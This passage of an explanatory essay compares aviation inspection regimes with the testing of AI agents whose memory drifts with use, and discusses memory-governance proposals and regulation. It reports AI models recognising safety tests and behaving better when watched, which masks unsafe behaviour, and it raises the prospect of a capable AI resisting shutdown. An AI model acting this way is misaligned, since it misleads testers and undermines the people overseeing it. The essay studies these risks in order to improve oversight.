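Comparing a used agent with a reset copy removes the effect of evaluation awareness only if both recognise the test equally often. The used agent may recognise it more easily. Its memory is full of real customers, so an invented one stands out, and it may also contain records of earlier tests. In this made-up example, both behave well when they recognise a test:

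| | Reset copy | Used agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised | 20% | 80% |
| Unsafe actions when it recognises the test | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe actions when it does not | 10% | 15% |
| Unsafe actions measured | 8.4% | 4.6% |

In ordinary work, the used agent is 50% more likely to act unsafely, but in the test its unsafe actions appear to have fallen by almost half, so a tester would conclude that experience had made it safer.

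The best way to deal with models recognising tests is to make the tests indistinguishable from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, reports that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. The simulations also predicted the new rate of a kind of misbehaviour better than simpler methods did when its frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

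This reply may not hold for long, because a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers static tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and Infobae reports the company's warning that inconsistent tool responses can expose even a simulation based on real conversations. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. A test of an AI system may therefore need replacing with every new model, unlike an instrument that can find a 2 mm crack today, which will still find one in ten years.

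### Whether AI would allow survivable failures

Aviation became safe partly by learning from accidents. Vivaero's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* (2025) puts deaths in civil aviation at about 185,000 since powered flight began, but the risk of dying on a US airline over the past five years at almost zero. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) describes how NASA overhauled its approach to safety only after losing the space shuttle *Challenger*, and raises the question of what it would take for AI developers to do the same.

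Decker expects AI to become safe in the same way. He doesn't think people have to wait for disasters, since engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for deviations. Recent events give some support to this view. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Cursor corrected how it scored its coding model.

Others argue that the first serious failure could be the last. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* says that a badly built steam engine at worst kills its driver, while a mistake with an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten adds that methods which control a weak system may fail once it is strong enough to resist them. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people would probably learn little even if they survived. Engineers could work out from the wreckage why the submersible *Titan* imploded, but experts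 would not know what the AI had been thinking.

Much depends on whether dangerous failures would resemble the small ones that precede them. Decker is probably right about drift in today's office and coding agents, because people can switch these systems off and restore them. METR also reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack, so investigators can sometimes find out why AI agents failed. But none of this is good evidence about a system that could prevent people from switching it off, and the case for caution is stronger for such a system.

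Survivable failures are also useful only if someone acts on them. Ten MD-11 bearings had broken without causing a crash, but UPS Flight 2976 still lost its engine.

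## Applying inspection and life limits to AI systems

Airlines inspect an aircraft at set intervals, counted in flights, report the damage they find, and stop flying the aircraft at a limit supported by tests. The operator of an AI system could copy all of these routines. But most of them depend on knowing how the system changes with use, and ordinary tests before release reveal little about this.

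### An agent tested on 1,000 tasks and used for 50,000

Suppose a firm tests an office agent on 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, then uses it for 50,000. An agent that fails seriously on 0.3 per cent of tasks would pass this test about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. But at that rate, the agent would have about 150 serious failures in 50,000 tasks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, the firm would have to test the agent on about 150,000 tasks without a serious failure.

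These figures assume that the agent never changes. If it started every test task with an empty memory, all 1,000 tests were of a new agent and don't show how it performs after use. If it did all 1,000 tasks in a row and kept its memory, the result covers the first 2 per cent of its planned service.

Even a test that lets the agent's memory build up is weak evidence about sudden changes. Suppose each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a misleading record that makes the agent permanently unsafe. The agent would get through the test unchanged 90 per cent of the time, but would have a 99 per cent chance of changing within 50,000 tasks.

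### Setting a retest interval

Aircraft engineers divide the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical by a safety factor. A similar formula for an agent would be

retest interval = (highest acceptable rate − current rate) ÷ (rise per task × safety factor)

Suppose the agent does something unsafe but minor in 2 per cent of tasks, the firm will accept no more than 5 per cent, and it wants three chances to notice a rise. The interval then depends on a rate of change that nobody has measured:

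| Rise per 1,000 tasks (percentage points) | Tasks until the rate reaches 5% | Retest interval (tasks) | Rate after 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 7% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 52% |

The 1,000-task test is too small to distinguish between these cases. If the agent did something unsafe 10 times in the first 500 tasks and 10 times in the last 500, the true rates in the two halves could still differ by about 1.7 percentage points. The fastest rise in the table would produce a difference of only half a point. The firm could therefore defend retesting every 1,000 tasks or not retesting at all.

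The table also assumes a steady rise. If most of the change comes in the first few dozen tasks, as it did for the household agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, the firm should test early and can then test less often. If the change is sudden, retests give no warning, but they limit how long the agent stays faulty to about half an interval on average. Without better information, a sensible operator would start with a short interval, perhaps 500 tasks, and lengthen it gradually as results came in.

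Cursor already tests every new version of its coding model before releasing it. Regular retesting of agents that change through memory seems to be confined to research. One obstacle is that every customer's agent has a different memory, often full of private records, so the developer can't test every agent and may have no right to read those records. Customers could run the tests themselves, but few have realistic test tasks or anyone trained to judge the answers. They would also need to replace the tasks as models learned to recognise them.

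### Counting tasks or memory writes

If a firm tests its agents once a month, an agent that handles 20 emails a day will handle about 600 between tests, and one that handles 400 a day will handle about 12,000. Aloha Airlines made a similar mistake when it scheduled inspections by flying hours, because its aircraft made unusually short flights and so completed more of them between inspections.

Software can easily count tasks, stored records or training updates, but someone has to decide which count matters. The number of stored messages was a fair guide to risk for Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office assistants, but the number of stored notes was probably a poor guide for Zhao and colleagues' agents after the early rise.

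Researchers already measure the interval between tests in tasks or messages, but no company appears to publish a retest schedule for its agents in these units. Calendar time would still matter, because stored addresses and prices go out of date even when an agent is idle, much as a parked aircraft corrodes.

### Limits on use and full-length tests

A new airliner is limited to half the number of flights its test airframe has completed. Under the same rule, an AI agent tested for 1,000 tasks in a row would have to stop after 500, and it would need a test of 100,000 tasks before it could work through 50,000.

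At one minute per task, that test would take 69 days. The firm can't shorten it by splitting the tasks among many agents, because what an agent does at task 50,000 may depend on everything it has stored by then. Running a hundred agents for 1,000 tasks each would work well for finding sudden changes that are equally likely at every task. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per task, about ten of the agents would change. But this shorter test would miss any problem that begins only after 5,000 tasks.

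A developer that replaces its model every few months may not want to wait 69 days. It could release the agent earlier and keep a test copy ahead of it by running the copy at twice the pace on recorded or simulated tasks. This is easier to do with agents than with aircraft, since copying an agent costs almost nothing. But simulated customers don't react as real ones would, so the test copy's memory would gradually diverge from the memories of the agents in service.

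Stopping at a limit is also easier with an agent than with an aircraft, because the operator can restore a tested version of the agent's memory and keep using it. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after it had behaved erratically in long ones, then raised the limit in stages. No commercial agent appears to have a comparable limit on accumulated memory. A firm has little reason to adopt one when nobody requires it and each reset discards records that its staff find useful.

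### Sharing incident reports

AI companies publish accounts of failures, as Cursor did with the fault in its scoring and OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But they choose what to disclose, and other companies may never learn of an incident that one company considers trivial. The ten broken MD-11 bearings were easier to connect than AI failures would be, because they were all the same part.

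A report would need to include the model version, the number of tasks the agent had done, and copies of its memory from before and after the failure to be useful for studying drift. The memory is the hardest to share, because it may contain customers' letters and staff records. A firm could remove the names and publish only the records the agent had read before it failed, but it would first have to work out which ones mattered.

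### Gates and logs for an agent's memory

Some researchers want to control what enters an agent's memory instead of testing the agent after it has changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), which places a layer of checks between the agent and its stored records.

When the agent needs information, the system retrieves the records closest in meaning to the request. A read gate then removes any that come from an untrusted source, that the user has no permission to see, or that have gone stale. Freshness falls with the time *t* since the record was last used:

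freshness = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ)

Here η sets how long records last and κ sets the shape of the decline. With κ at 1, η at 30 days and a gate that rejects anything below 0.5, an unused record expires after about 21 days. But each valid use restarts that period, so a misleading record that the agent consults every day might never expire.

A write gate compares each record the agent tries to store with a set of protected facts and rejects any record that contradicts them. This could stop a false record that refunds need no approval, if the protected facts include the rule requiring it. It would not have stopped the two emails about severance pay that led an assistant to invent an offer, because both were accurate and neither contradicted anything.

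The system also keeps a working memory, which the agent can rewrite and summarise, and a permanent log of the original observations. It periodically corrects the working memory against the log. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. Successive summaries turn this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. With the log, the system can recover what the user originally said.

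### Why distance is not harm

To measure drift, Lam and colleagues use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their measure is

drift = 1 − similarity between the embeddings of the memory and of the true record

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The log is a substitute for a perfectly accurate record, which nobody has.

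This distance can be small when the harm is large. Changing one digit of a bank account number would barely alter the embedding of a long memory, but could send a payment to a stranger. Rewriting the whole memory in a different style might alter it more without harming anyone. An agent can also become less safe by using a perfect copy of its log. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found high violation rates in assistants that searched widely through their old messages. If those messages were accurate, they would show almost no drift on this measure. Lam and colleagues call the distance a proxy for corrupted meaning, and they don't show how it relates to harm.

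They also argue that regular correction limits drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, then *T* updates can add up to *T*ε. If the system corrects the memory every *N* updates, the error can reach only about *N*ε, plus whatever error remains after correction. With ε = 0.001, correcting every 200 updates keeps the added error to at most 0.2. Without correction, the limit after 50,000 updates is 50, which is uninformative because this measure can't exceed 2.

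The argument is valid, but it assumes that the error per update has a known maximum and that correction works. To choose *N*, an operator would need to know ε, just as an engineer needs an alloy's crack-growth constants. Lam and colleagues give no measured value for ε and have not tested SSGM. They propose experiments, including one to check whether drift levels off in agents with the gates and correction while it keeps rising in agents without them.

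### Keeping new information reversible

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest delaying changes that are hard to undo. New facts and preferences go first into a fast memory outside the model, where the operator can correct or delete them. The operator watches how the system uses them, and only patterns that prove stable go into the weights, after tests of whether earlier behaviour has survived. A set of rules between the memory and the weights covers who can write to the memory, where each record came from and when it expires.

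This would make mistakes easier to reverse but would not prevent them, since the agents in the memory experiments became less safe through this kind of reversible memory. Watching how an agent uses a new record also means letting it act on that record, possibly with real customers.

Abbas and colleagues measure drift by counting how often two successive versions handle the same request differently, for example when one answers it and the other passes it to a person. If this happens on 30 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 3 per cent. A change may be an improvement, so someone has to review the 30 cases. The measure also misses changes in the content of answers. If an agent offered £15,000 in severance last month and offers £20,000 today in response to the same request, it would show no drift because it answered both times. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also scoring answers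 for correctness.

The paper's title stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, a score for a whole system. The score is the value of correctly completed work minus the costs of running the model, repeating failed attempts, human review and expected failures. Failures too serious to price, such as a severe medical error, have a fixed limit on their probability instead, so a system can't offset them with low costs. Abbas and colleagues describe their work as conceptual and report no experiments on the score or the memory scheme.

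### How regulators treat systems that keep learning

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. A manufacturer can use data from aircraft in service to train a new version of a learned system, but each version has to go through safety assurance again. Repeating assurance after every change is impossible for a system that changes continuously, so the safety case has to cover the learning process. The FAA treats that as a research problem and suggests that learning systems may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

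The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) built its March 2024 guidance around frozen models, whose weights don't change after training. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to the drone blog 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, these exclude systems that learn in service. In June 2026 EASA published further draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward (EASA, 2026). Guidance can cover this method without allowing a system to keep learning in flight.

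An office agent with fixed weights but a growing memory still adapts as it works, so it doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The FAA's test is whether a system adapts in its operating environment, so the agent would probably count as learning AI. A rule that only froze the weights would not cover this adaptation.

US medical-device law lets a manufacturer make some changes to an approved device without a new application if the regulator has agreed to them beforehand. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test and introduce each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

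This kind of plan suits a program that reads scans and will be retrained on images from more hospitals, because the manufacturer can set a minimum accuracy for every new version. It suits an office agent less well, because nobody can list in advance what the agent will store. The developer could instead agree on limits to the agent's behaviour, such as a maximum rate of privacy violations on a fixed test.

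Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops). A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Developers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act doesn't set a retest interval in tasks or days.

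These duties have not yet taken effect. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary office assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category. The Act doesn't define what it means to continue to learn, so it is unclear whether an agent that only accumulates memory would be covered.

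Aviation has its own route under the Act, and EASA is writing rules for it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in data after deployment. That is useful, but an authority would still need a way to judge whether the applicant's proposed interval between checks was short enough.

### The case against heavy inspection

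Frequent retesting can take more tasks than the work it protects. In the earlier example, a firm that feared a rise of 1 percentage point per 1,000 tasks would retest every 1,000 tasks. To have a four in five chance of detecting the first rise, from 2 to 3 per cent, it would need about 3,800 test tasks for the used agent and as many for a reset copy. Even if it tested the reset copy only once, fifty retests would take about 190,000 tasks, nearly four times as many as the work itself. A firm with 100 similar agents could give each one 38 test tasks to estimate their average drift, but it could not tell which one had gone wrong.

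Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a change, an agent that never changes has a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in fifty retests. The firm could require stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more real changes or need larger tests.

Each false alarm may cause the firm to lose something useful. An agent's memory can hold a customer's new address or a correction to an earlier mistake, and wiping its records of past refusals could make it less safe. Lam and colleagues warn that strict gates would add delay and might reject a genuine change of address because it contradicts the old one.

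The FAA warns against undue burdens on low-risk systems, since operators need experience with these systems before they can judge riskier ones. The amount of checking worth doing depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose staff review 5 per cent of an agent's tasks at £4 per review, which averages 20p across all tasks, and this cuts serious failures from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 5,000. If a failure costs £500, the review avoids an average of 40p in losses per task, which is more than it costs. If a failure costs £100, the review avoids only 8p per task, which is less than it costs.

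Restricting what the agent can do may be cheaper than measuring how it changes. Abbas and colleagues recommend separating writing from authority to act, so that an assistant can draft a refund explanation but can't issue the refund without a separate check. Such an agent could drift a long way before it cost the firm any money, provided whoever approves the refunds reviews each one.
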